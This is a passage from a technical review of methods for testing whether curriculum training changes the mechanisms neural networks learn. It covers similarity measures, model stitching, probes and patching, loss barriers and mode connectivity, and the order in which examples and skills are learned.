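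The order in which a network learns features can change how strongly it represents them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A low CKA between a curriculum run and a shuffled run could therefore reflect which feature each run learned first, even if both use the features identically.

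CKA can also be too high. For two layers of p units filled with independent random noise, the score on n examples is about p / (n + p). With 4,000 units and 1,000 examples, unrelated layers therefore score about 0.8. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) cites work by Murphy and colleagues on this bias, and adds that CKA and related measures were not designed to establish that mechanisms are equal. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning no formula that gives the right value on average from a limited sample, and they propose a related distance that has one. Correcting for such biases can also change conclusions. With its corrections, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the evidence for larger models converging on shared representations depends on whether the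 measure is global or local.

Even with a better estimator, representational similarity would not reliably indicate functional similarity. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which CKA stayed high after researchers had removed enough of a network's activity to cut its accuracy by over 15%. In another, moving a single example in one of two identical representations reduced their CKA almost to zero. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still produced very similar outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show mathematically that either kind of similarity can occur without the other in two-layer linear networks. They also find that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom in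 how they represent a task, so a representational difference between two such networks may be more informative.

*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) points out that there is no external criterion for a good similarity score. In a curriculum experiment, the score between two shuffled runs can serve as the reference instead.

### Stitching one network to another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal activity. Researchers freeze both networks and connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, the receiver, through a small trainable map. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the receiver's original error. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found a minimal penalty at every layer when they stitched image classifiers trained from different random starting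 weights.

A low penalty is weak evidence that the two networks compute the answer in the same way. If the source has worked out the answer before the cut, the map can pass it on, whatever procedure produced it. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the map finds activity that leads the receiver to the right answers, without recreating the activity it normally receives. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) similarly notes that the map needs to produce only a small set of sufficient patterns and can ignore the natural variation in the receiver's activity.

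How researchers train the map also matters. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes training it on the task from the stricter requirement of fitting it directly to the receiver's own activity. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the usual test measures only the output, so it can miss differences in which inputs lead to the same internal activity. A high penalty is also ambiguous, because the map may be too simple or badly trained.

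### Probes, ablation and patching

The simple classifiers that Van der Wal and colleagues trained on their models' internal activity are called probes. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the units' values and predicts, for instance, "plural" if the sum exceeds a threshold. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present in a form a weighted sum can extract, but not that the network uses it. Researchers also need to check that the probe fails when they shuffle its labels or apply it to an untrained network.

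Researchers have to intervene on a network's internal activity to find out what the network uses. In ablation, they remove part of that activity, by setting it to zero or to its average, and record which answers change. In activation patching, they save the activity at some point in the network as it processes one input, then insert it while the network processes another. Suppose they save the activity for "the keys" and insert it during "the key". If the predicted verb changes from "is" to "are", the patched activity carried grammatical number and the later layers used it.

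Lampinen and colleagues ran this type of intervention on one of their networks. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the activity patterns for "present" and "absent", then added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answers about that feature on every test item and didn't affect its answers about the other feature, except when the changes were extremely large. The network still relied on the hard feature, even though it took up less of the activity.

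Interventions can mislead as well. Ablating a component by setting its output to zero may give later layers an input they never received in training, so the network may fail because of the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the component. Other parts of the network may also compensate for the ablated component, which hides its usual role. Patching results hold only for the kinds of input pairs tested. Since the units of two networks don't correspond, researchers have to compare patterns of effects, such as the layer at which patching first flips the answer, and check how much these patterns vary between seeds.

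### Two ways to add on a clock face

None of the behavioural tests can distinguish two networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The task was addition modulo 59, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 58. It has only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and networks that answer all of them correctly have no errors to compare and no inputs on which they disagree.

Both networks arrange the numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock. The procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock adds the two angles, which involves multiplying coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 2 and 6 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives the sum, 8. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, which has no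 direction, so the method fails even though that sum is also 8. The Pizza's score for the right answer is multiplied by |cos(θ/2)|, where θ is the angle between the inputs. This factor is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.5 for 2 + 6 and 0 for 1 + 7. A network can still reach full accuracy by combining several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

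Zhong and colleagues derived a test from each difference. Averaging treats both inputs alike, so under the Pizza a small change to either input's internal code should affect the output in the same way. Their measure of this symmetry, the average cosine similarity of the two slopes, was 99.37% in one network and 33.36% in the other. The second test uses the scores for correct answers, which should depend on the distance between the inputs under the Pizza but not under the Clock:

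distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs at the same distance / spread among all pairs

Spread here is the standard deviation. The ratio was 0.17 in the first network and 0.85 in the second. When all but one circle was ablated, the first network's accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs, while the second's did not depend on distance. So the first network was the Pizza. On its isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs, but the Clock formula still explained 75%, so a team that knew only the Clock might have accepted it as a rough fit.

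Data order did not cause this difference. The Pizza network had constant attention, meaning it always gave both inputs equal weight, while the Clock network could vary the weights. The tests also required somebody to understand both algorithms first, and they don't transfer to other tasks. Even on this task, only 34% of the single-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Some networks may combine the two procedures.

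Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes both as versions of one template, in which neurons with different frequencies each narrow down the possible sums until a single answer stands out. It compares them to one search algorithm programmed with different data structures. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025) goes further, using statistics from hundreds of circuits to argue that the two architectures learn geometrically equivalent representations. The disagreement is largely about how much detail belongs in the description of an algorithm. Curriculum researchers face the same choice and should make it before they see the results, since a more detailed description will yield more differences.

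### A trace of when the network learned something

Training order can also leave a lasting mark inside a network without any sign that the network solves the task differently. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights on six data sets in sequence, for five epochs each. All six contained the same kinds of questions about famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. A linear probe could then tell people in the first data set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not trained on. When the six data sets were mixed from the start, the probe's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

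The trace reflects when the model last trained on a data set more than when it first did. Retraining on one of the earlier data sets moved that data set's average activity to the "most recent" end of the line. Training for 15 epochs also moved a data set further along than training for 5. Simple properties such as the size of the activity or the model's confidence could not fully explain the probe's success.

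Training for another 30 epochs on all six data sets mixed together reduced the probe's accuracy to about 63%, but mostly in the first few epochs. The mixed training didn't reward the distinction, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent wasn't pushed to remove it either, because it didn't interfere with the task.

After further fine-tuning, the model could report with about 80% accuracy which of two training stages a name came from, so later layers can use the information. The researchers don't claim that the model uses it when answering ordinary questions. To call the trace a mechanism effect, one would have to remove it and show that the answers change. CKA would probably fail to detect the trace, because the plane that best separates the six averages contains only 1.13% of the variance in the model's activity.

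### Matching the measure to the claim

The table pairs levels of sameness with the measures that bear on them. Equal accuracy needs only an ordinary test set.

| Level | Measure | Evidence of a difference | What can still differ if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Error consistency | κ below the seed baseline at equal accuracy | Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
| Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Rule-separating tests | Answers that follow different rules | Rules that nobody tested; procedures with identical outputs |
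| Representation | CKA, stitching, probes | Scores outside the seed baseline | How the network uses the information |
| Internal computation | Ablation, patching, tests derived from a known algorithm | The same intervention has different effects | Anything below the chosen level of detail |

A difference in representation is a reason to look for a difference in computation, but only a difference in behaviour or the interventions in the last row can confirm that the computation differs.

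### Comparing at matched loss and at the end

Most of these measures drift during training, so a curriculum run that is merely ahead can appear to have found a different solution. Suppose the curriculum run has 90% accuracy at some step and the shuffled run has 80%, which means their κ cannot exceed 0.62. If pairs of shuffled runs at equal accuracy usually reach 0.70, the curriculum seems to have changed which items the network gets wrong, although it may only have changed how fast the network learns. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss largely removes this problem, but equal loss does not guarantee equal accuracy, so accuracy needs checking too.

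Internal measures can keep changing after a skill has stopped improving. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the share of activity devoted to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and grew fastest while the hard feature was improving. A comparison at one matched loss could therefore measure two runs at different points in this growth. Comparing them at a series of matched losses is safer, both between arms and between pairs of shuffled runs. If the two arms' curves coincide throughout, the measure gives no evidence of more than a speed effect. If the curves separate partway and meet again at convergence, the arms took different routes to the same final value.

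Comparing the final networks also needs care, because a curriculum run may have introduced its hardest examples only recently. Since the recency trace decays, both arms can finish with the same long stretch of training on the full shuffled set, which gives short-lived traces of the last stage time to fade before measurement.

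## Testing whether two networks lie in the same low-loss region

Researchers can also compare two networks by mixing their weights in different proportions and testing each mixture. If every mixture performs about as well as the originals, the two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Researchers can run this test without guessing which rule either network has learned, which makes it attractive for curriculum experiments. But the result is less closely tied to mechanism than it first appears.

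### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the full lists of weights of two networks with the same architecture. Linear interpolation gives a new network for every α between 0 and 1:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B

At α = 0.25, each weight is three parts network A's and one part network B's. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along this line, above the value interpolated from the two ends:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)]

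In this made-up example, the barrier is 0.45.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the mixture | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Interpolated from the ends | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| Rise | 0 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 |

Two networks with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity.

Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead. That works if the losses are about equal, but a curriculum run and a shuffled run may end with different losses. If the loss climbed evenly from 0.20 to 0.30 between the two networks, the plain average would give a barrier of 0.05 even though there is no hump. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses the interpolated version, which avoids this problem, and compares runs at the first checkpoint where each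 reaches 95% test accuracy.

### Splitting one network into copies

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the barrier to find when in training the order of the data stops affecting where an image classifier ends up. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They measured the classification error at 30 points on the line between the trained copies and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

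At k = 0, the copies shared only their initial weights. The error on the line rose by less than a percentage point for a small classifier of handwritten digits, but it rose to the level of random guessing for the larger networks. For those networks, two ordinary shuffles of the training data were therefore enough to produce about the largest barrier this measure can show.

The barrier shrank as the split came later. The table shows how late the split had to be for the barrier to disappear on test images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection.

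| Network | Images | Latest split needed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which might have explained the trend. Frankle and colleagues checked this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training the copies for a full-length run after the split, whatever the value of k, and the barriers were the same.

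The learning rate also affects whether two networks are linearly connected. In *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning* (2024), CIFAR-10 networks that started from the same weights but trained on different data orders were linearly connected only when the researchers lowered the learning rate to 0.0003.

### Giving one copy a curriculum

The splitting experiment needs only one more copy to test a curriculum. Researchers would train a network on shuffled data for k steps, then train two copies on different shuffles and a third on a curriculum. Let S and S′ be the shuffled copies at the end of training, and C the curriculum copy. The difference can be attributed to the curriculum only if the barriers between C and each of the other two exceed the barrier between S and S′. Repeating the experiment from several starts would provide the distances for a permutation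 test. A fourth copy trained with a random curriculum would show whether the growing training set explains the higher barriers. Every copy should receive the same image augmentations, which is possible if data order and augmentation have separate seeds, as in *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023).

Choosing k is difficult. If k = 0, the curriculum governs all of training, but in larger image classifiers the barrier between two copies trained on different shuffles is already at its ceiling. A k large enough to remove that barrier would make a barrier to the curriculum copy much more informative, but by then the network has trained on the hard examples that an easy-first curriculum is supposed to postpone.

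One way around this is to use a small network with almost no barrier at k = 0, and another is to change the starting point. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) first trained networks to copy the outputs of an untrained network. Runs that started from the resulting weights and used different batch orders ended in roughly the same linear region, while runs from the original random weights had a significantly larger barrier between them.

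No published experiment appears to have measured the barrier between a curriculum run and a shuffled run from the same starting point. The closest case is *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), where networks learned one task and then trained either on a second task alone or on both together. Straight low-loss paths connected the jointly trained solution to both the first-task solution and the sequentially trained solution. *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) points out that this depends on both runs starting from the first-task solution. Because both runs had already trained on the first task alone, comparing them can't show what that early stage did.

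Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, varied the early stage to find a starting point from which a heavily pruned network (one with most of its weights removed) could still train to full accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on only the easiest examples for 200 steps gave as good a starting point as training on all the examples for 400. That looks like a speed effect, but they measured the accuracy of the pruned networks, not the distance between easy-first and shuffled solutions.

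In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) show how tightly such an experiment can control the data. They trained 32 small language models, four for each of eight seeds. Models with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical through step 199 of 9,536. At step 200, three of the four received a different text in one row of a 256-row batch. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had not, but by the end of training the researchers could no longer detect the difference.

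The final barrier between an altered model and its unaltered twin was 3.0% of the barrier between models with different seeds. However, the twins' weights were 44.1% as far apart as those of models with different seeds, so distance in weight space is a poor substitute for the barrier. The 3.0% is hard to interpret on its own because changing the seed also changed the initial weights.

### BERT runs that fall into two clusters

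*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that the region where a training run ends can predict how the network handles unfamiliar sentences. The study used 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned, varying only the data order and the initial weights of the final layer (the classifier head).

The key test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. In some pairs, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. A network that relies on word overlap wrongly labels the first sentence as implying the second, because both contain the same words. HANS also tests whether a network treats a sentence as implying any unbroken run of words in it, or any complete grammatical part of it. A network using the latter shortcut would infer "The baker left" from "If the baker left, the guests ate".

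Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the word-overlap pairs with the five that did worst. Lines between two good models or two bad ones generally had no barrier in the ordinary validation loss, but lines between a good model and a bad one had a barrier.

To group all 100 models, they replaced the barrier with the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. The two can differ when the loss dips along the line. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. The ordinary barrier is zero because no mixture is worse than the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.08 because the loss rises by that much between the two dips. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports mixtures with lower loss than either original, and in those cases also measures the rise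 from the dips.

The convexity gap split the models into a cluster of 88 and a cluster of 12.

| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation set | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS word-overlap pairs | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Networks in the smaller cluster treat a sentence much like an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster use grammar, but this also makes them more prone to accept any complete grammatical part of a sentence. The two clusters therefore seem to use different shortcuts, and simply ranking them from good to bad would miss this difference.

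A second set of 100 BERT models, trained to detect whether two questions have the same meaning, also formed two clusters, but the evidence that these clusters use different strategies is weaker. They differed by 1.2 points on a test with reordered words, and their difference on the ordinary validation set was larger relative to the usual spread. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the word-order test may not capture what separates the clusters.

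They also used the question models to check whether runs change cluster during fine-tuning. Runs near the boundary tended to drift into the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to it. This suggests that more training would not have brought the central runs of the two clusters together, but three epochs of fine-tuning provide limited evidence about convergence.

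Order and head initialization varied together in these runs, so either one, or some combination of the two, could have decided the cluster, and the results don't prove that data order can change the solution. A third task comes closer to isolating order, because the software apparently gave every run the same initial head. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models on this task, which was to judge whether sentences are grammatical. One model landed outside the common region. It scored 0.576 on sentences from unfamiliar sources, where the others averaged 0.537, and almost the same as the others on familiar sources. One run in 48 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 11%. All the orders were also random, so even a solid result would not show that sorting by difficulty matters. Juneja and colleagues name data scheduling as a possible influence on which region a run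 ends in, but leave it to future work.

The clusters also depend on the set-up. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters. Training BERT's head alone before the rest of the network also removed most of the clustering, probably because every run then starts full fine-tuning from nearly the same weights. A curriculum study could train the head first to lower its baseline barrier. It is also uncertain whether the humps themselves are what matters, since the distance between the weights predicted HANS scores about as well as the convexity gap did, and the ordinary barrier predicted them less well.

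### The same function with its units renumbered

Two networks can compute exactly the same function even when there is a large barrier between them. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units that leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the network always outputs x.

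Swapping the two units doesn't change the function, but halfway between the two versions, all four weights and every output are 0. If the training inputs are 1 and −1 and the loss is the mean squared error, the loss rises from 0 at one end to 1 in the middle, then falls back to 0 at the other end.

In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth and colleagues looked for a renumbering, or permutation, of one network's units that would line them up with another's. *BUMP* reports that they found pairs of networks whose barrier disappeared after this alignment. Alignment methods can't try every permutation, because a layer of 512 units has 512 × 511 × 510 × … × 1 of them. If a barrier remains after alignment, the method may just have missed the right permutation.

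*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) extends the idea to whole training runs. It compares networks that started from different weights and saw different batch orders. A single permutation of one network's units, typically computed at the end of training, removed the loss barrier between the two runs at every stage. Runs that look unrelated in weight space may have developed in much the same way, with their units in a different order. Curriculum researchers could align a curriculum run with a shuffled run once, then apply the same permutation to earlier pairs of checkpoints with equal loss. They could then look for a stage at which the barrier between these runs is higher than the barrier between two aligned shuffled runs.

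Alignment matters less when both copies come from a partly trained parent, because they inherit its numbering of units. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* skips alignment for that reason. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within each attention head in BERT, but the best match they found left the units where they were. Renumbering is therefore unlikely to explain their clusters, though they could not rule it out.

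### What a barrier implies about mechanism

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) conjectures that two networks use different mechanisms if they remain linearly disconnected after allowing for such symmetries. It counts two networks as sharing a mechanism if they are invariant to the same changes in the input, such as a new background. Networks can meet this definition without performing the same internal computation.

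The main experiment added a tiny box to CIFAR-10 images, at a position that indicated the label. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it did not use it. The straight line between the two kinds of network had a loss barrier even after alignment, although a simple curve of low loss connected them.

They then took networks trained with the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. After fine-tuning with a large learning rate, the networks were separated from the original ones by a loss barrier and no longer relied on the box. With a small or medium learning rate, they generally stayed linearly connected to the originals and kept using the box. In one test, where 60% of the original training images had contained the box, networks fine-tuned on 2,500 clean images still gave the answer indicated by the box on 83% to 90% of test images whose real content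 the researchers had randomized. A rule learned early can evidently survive a later stage of clean data. But the experiment had no arm trained on the same images shuffled together, so it doesn't measure an effect of order.

The conjecture fits these results, and Lubana and colleagues prove it in a simplified setting with one hidden layer. It is hard to refute in larger networks because a barrier between two networks that behave alike could mean that the search missed a permutation that would remove it.

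Two networks can have no loss barrier between them and still use different mechanisms. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data and that the target equals both. Network A outputs x₁ and network B outputs x₂. Every mixture of the two networks outputs (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂, which is correct on all the training data, so the barrier is zero. But on the new input (1, 0), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

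Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it mainly theoretical, expecting it when the two mechanisms are similarly complex. I would take it more seriously for curricula, because the rules that two data orders favour could easily be about equally complex. Researchers can guard against it by also measuring the loss along the line on inputs where the candidate rules disagree. In the example, if x₁ is the right answer on the new input, the squared error rises from 0 at A to 1 at B, while the loss on ordinary data stays flat.

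### Confinement without a loss barrier

Curved paths of low loss often connect networks even when the straight line between them has a barrier. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that the networks along such a path make different predictions on test data, so they are not just renumbered copies of one another. Training settles in one place even though it could move along the path while keeping the loss low. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the noise in stochastic gradient descent keeps it there.

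They illustrate this with a valley whose floor is level but whose width varies. Let y be the position along the floor, x the distance to one side of it, and g(y) the steepness of the walls, so that

L = ½ g(y)x².

The loss is zero everywhere on the valley floor, where x = 0. Random batches keep moving the weights sideways off the floor, and at noise level T the average of x² is T/g(y). This motion pushes the weights, on average, towards wider parts of the valley, as if the floor had a height proportional to T ln g(y). Di Carlo and colleagues call a narrow stretch an entropic barrier. Larger learning rates and smaller batches raise T, which strengthens the push.

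To test this in real networks, they trained image classifiers from different random weights and found low-loss curves connecting them. The curvature of the loss, which corresponds to the steepness of the walls, rose sharply away from the ends of each curve. They then placed a network partway along a curve and continued training it, moving it back onto the curve every 15 steps. The network drifted to the nearer end, even when the loss was slightly higher there, and drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

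Di Carlo and colleagues also repeated the splitting experiment. As k increased, the loss barrier between the copies faded before the bump in curvature did. Two copies can therefore have no loss barrier between them even though noisy training is very unlikely to move a network from one to the other. In principle, an early curriculum stage could have a lasting effect in this way without leaving a loss barrier. Testing this would require measuring curvature along the line from the curriculum copy to a shuffled copy and comparing it with curvature along the line between two shuffled copies, which can also have a bump.

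## Networks learn examples in a similar order

Networks trained on shuffled data tend to learn examples in a similar order each time. If that order already runs from easy to hard, an easy-first curriculum may do little to change it.

### Learned epochs and rank correlation

The learned epoch of an example is the first epoch from which the network classifies it correctly until training ends. If ŷ(t) is the network's answer after epoch t, y is the right answer and T is the last epoch, then

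learned epoch = min { t* : ŷ(t) = y for every t from t* to T }

The table follows three made-up images through eight epochs.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Learned epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | 5 |
| Image B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | 8 |
| Image C | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | none |

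The network first gets image A right at epoch 2 but gets it wrong at epoch 4, so A's learned epoch is 5. One late mistake moves image B's learned epoch from 4 to 8. Wu and colleagues assign T + 1 to images like C, which the network gets wrong at the end of training.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two runs agree on the order. We rank the examples by learned epoch within each run and let d be the difference between an example's two ranks. For n examples without ties,

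ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and about 0 for unrelated orders. Suppose one run learns five images at epochs 3, 8, 12, 20 and 45, and another learns them at epochs 6, 10, 31, 25 and 90. The second run's ranks are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 0.9.

ρ depends only on ranks, so a curriculum that halved every example's learned epoch would leave ρ at 1. A pure speed effect cannot change the order in which examples are learned, provided both runs have converged. So if ρ is lower between a curriculum run and a shuffled run than between two shuffled runs, the curriculum has changed at least the path that learning took.

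### The same images first

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained many networks of the same architecture with different initial weights and batches. For each image, they calculated the share of networks that classified it correctly after a given number of epochs. For most images, either nearly all the networks were correct or nearly none were. If 27 networks with 60% accuracy had learned independently, about 16 of them would have classified a typical image correctly.

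Hacohen and colleagues found this pattern in 27 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, in classifiers of smaller image sets, and in recurrent networks that sorted programming questions by language. When they trained groups of networks on different random parts of a training set, the groups learned to classify the examples in a common test set in almost the same order.

To compare architectures, they averaged each image's share over several lengths of training, so images learned early have high scores. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. ResNet-50's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet's and 0.87 with those of AlexNet, an older network with an error rate of 45% against ResNet-50's 24%. Averaging over a group cancels much of the variation between seeds, so these figures overstate how well two single runs would agree. If that variation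 is independent between networks, averages of 13 would correlate at 0.99 even if single runs correlated at only about 0.88.

Hacohen and colleagues also compared ResNet-50 with AlexNet at equal accuracy, much like a matched-loss comparison. Until AlexNet stopped improving, the two architectures got mostly the same images right. ResNet-50 then learned the remaining images that AlexNet classified correctly and went on to new ones. The researchers saw the same pattern when they removed the non-linear operations from a small classifier of five kinds of mammal. The linear networks stopped at 43% accuracy, while the original networks learned roughly the same images first and continued to 56%.

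### Where the shared order breaks down

The agreement disappeared on some artificial data. Hacohen and colleagues trained networks to sort small striped patches by colour and orientation, and to tell which of two heavily overlapping random clouds a point came from. Networks of the same architecture learned the patches in different orders, and the order for the points seemed independent across networks. Giving the mammal photographs random labels also removed the shared order, although the networks still memorised every training image.

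The order in which images are learned depends on the learner as well as the data. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple ones step by step, learned CIFAR-10 images in an order that correlated at only 0.35 with that of neural networks. When it used features from a trained network instead of raw pixels, its accuracy rose but the correlation fell to 0.05.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, offer a partial explanation. The principal components of a data set are the directions in which its examples vary, sorted from most variation to least. In a one-layer linear network, the error along component j after t steps is

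errorⱼ(t) = (1 − ε dⱼ)ᵗ × errorⱼ(0),

where ε is the learning rate and dⱼ measures the variation along that component. If ε dⱼ is 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps, but if it is 0.01, halving takes 69. Hacohen and Weinshall prove that deep linear networks follow the same pattern if their layers are wide enough. A network would then first learn the images that it can classify from the large components. When they rescaled the data to give every component equal variation, the agreement between convolutional networks weakened but did not vanish, so the components can't be the whole explanation.

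In *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021) also link the order to image statistics, using four data sets. But they report that agreement doesn't seem to depend on the labels, which is hard to reconcile with the random-label result. The two teams measured agreement differently, which may explain some of the conflict.

### Implicit and explicit curricula

Wu and colleagues call the order in which a network learns examples during shuffled training an implicit curriculum. They compared learned epochs on CIFAR-10 across 142 combinations of architecture and optimizer. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, agreed much more with one another than with fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Convolutional networks of the same type agreed even more. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the architecture,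 and scores from one kind of network may not match the order in which another kind learns examples without a curriculum.

They then tested whether explicit curricula could change this order. Each network trained on a fifth of the images for the first 80% of training, then on all of them. Starting with the easiest fifth changed the learning order little, while starting with the hardest fifth changed it most. Some of that change results from the schedule itself, because a network that trains only on hard images for most of the run can memorise them early.

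The paper describes the effect of the random curriculum in two slightly different ways. The main text reports no change in the order, while a figure caption reports a lower correlation with the usual order than under ordinary or easy-first training, but a higher one than under the anti-curriculum. The caption is probably more reliable, since it describes the correlations directly. A lower correlation is also to be expected, because a random fifth of the images includes hard ones that the network can memorise long before it trains on the rest.

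### Skills in language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn skills in a similar order. It used ten models from four families and 91 small tasks, and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation between learning orders (ρ) averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the families had trained on different data. Models learned to copy strings early, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and harder tasks. Some tasks combined simpler ones, such as forming a plural and then capitalising it. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts.

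The result depends heavily on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold at a fraction of each model's own best score on a task, average ρ fell to about 0.5, and some pairs were below 0.1. They point out that a weak model can pass this relative threshold without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold can inflate agreement, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place. If two models failed the same 45 of 90 tasks and learned the other 45 in unrelated orders, ρ would still be about 0.86. Some of the reported 0.81 may therefore come from the models failing the same tasks, and the size of this effect depends on how many tasks they never learned.

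Models also seem to learn broad grammatical categories in a stable order. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that, in every run, models learned which verbs take an object within about 100 steps, finer classes of verbs after that, and relative clauses only after 1,000. The study does not establish how much of this order comes from how often each pattern appears in the text.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained six seeds each of transformers, Mamba and RWKV. The last two process text without the transformer's attention mechanism. In all three designs, predictions first reflected how common each word was, then how often it followed the word before it, then longer sequences. From training step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that different models gave to the same words correlated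 at 0.93 or higher. But simple statistics such as word frequency explain up to 98% of the variation in such predictions, so networks could agree this closely and still compute their predictions in very different ways.

The timing of individual skills is less predictable. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the fifty PolyPythias models. The ability to continue a repeated sequence emerged at widely different training steps, and never emerged in some of the smaller models. The ability appeared when the network learned which earlier words to attend to. Patching those attention patterns into the preceding checkpoint recovered most of it.

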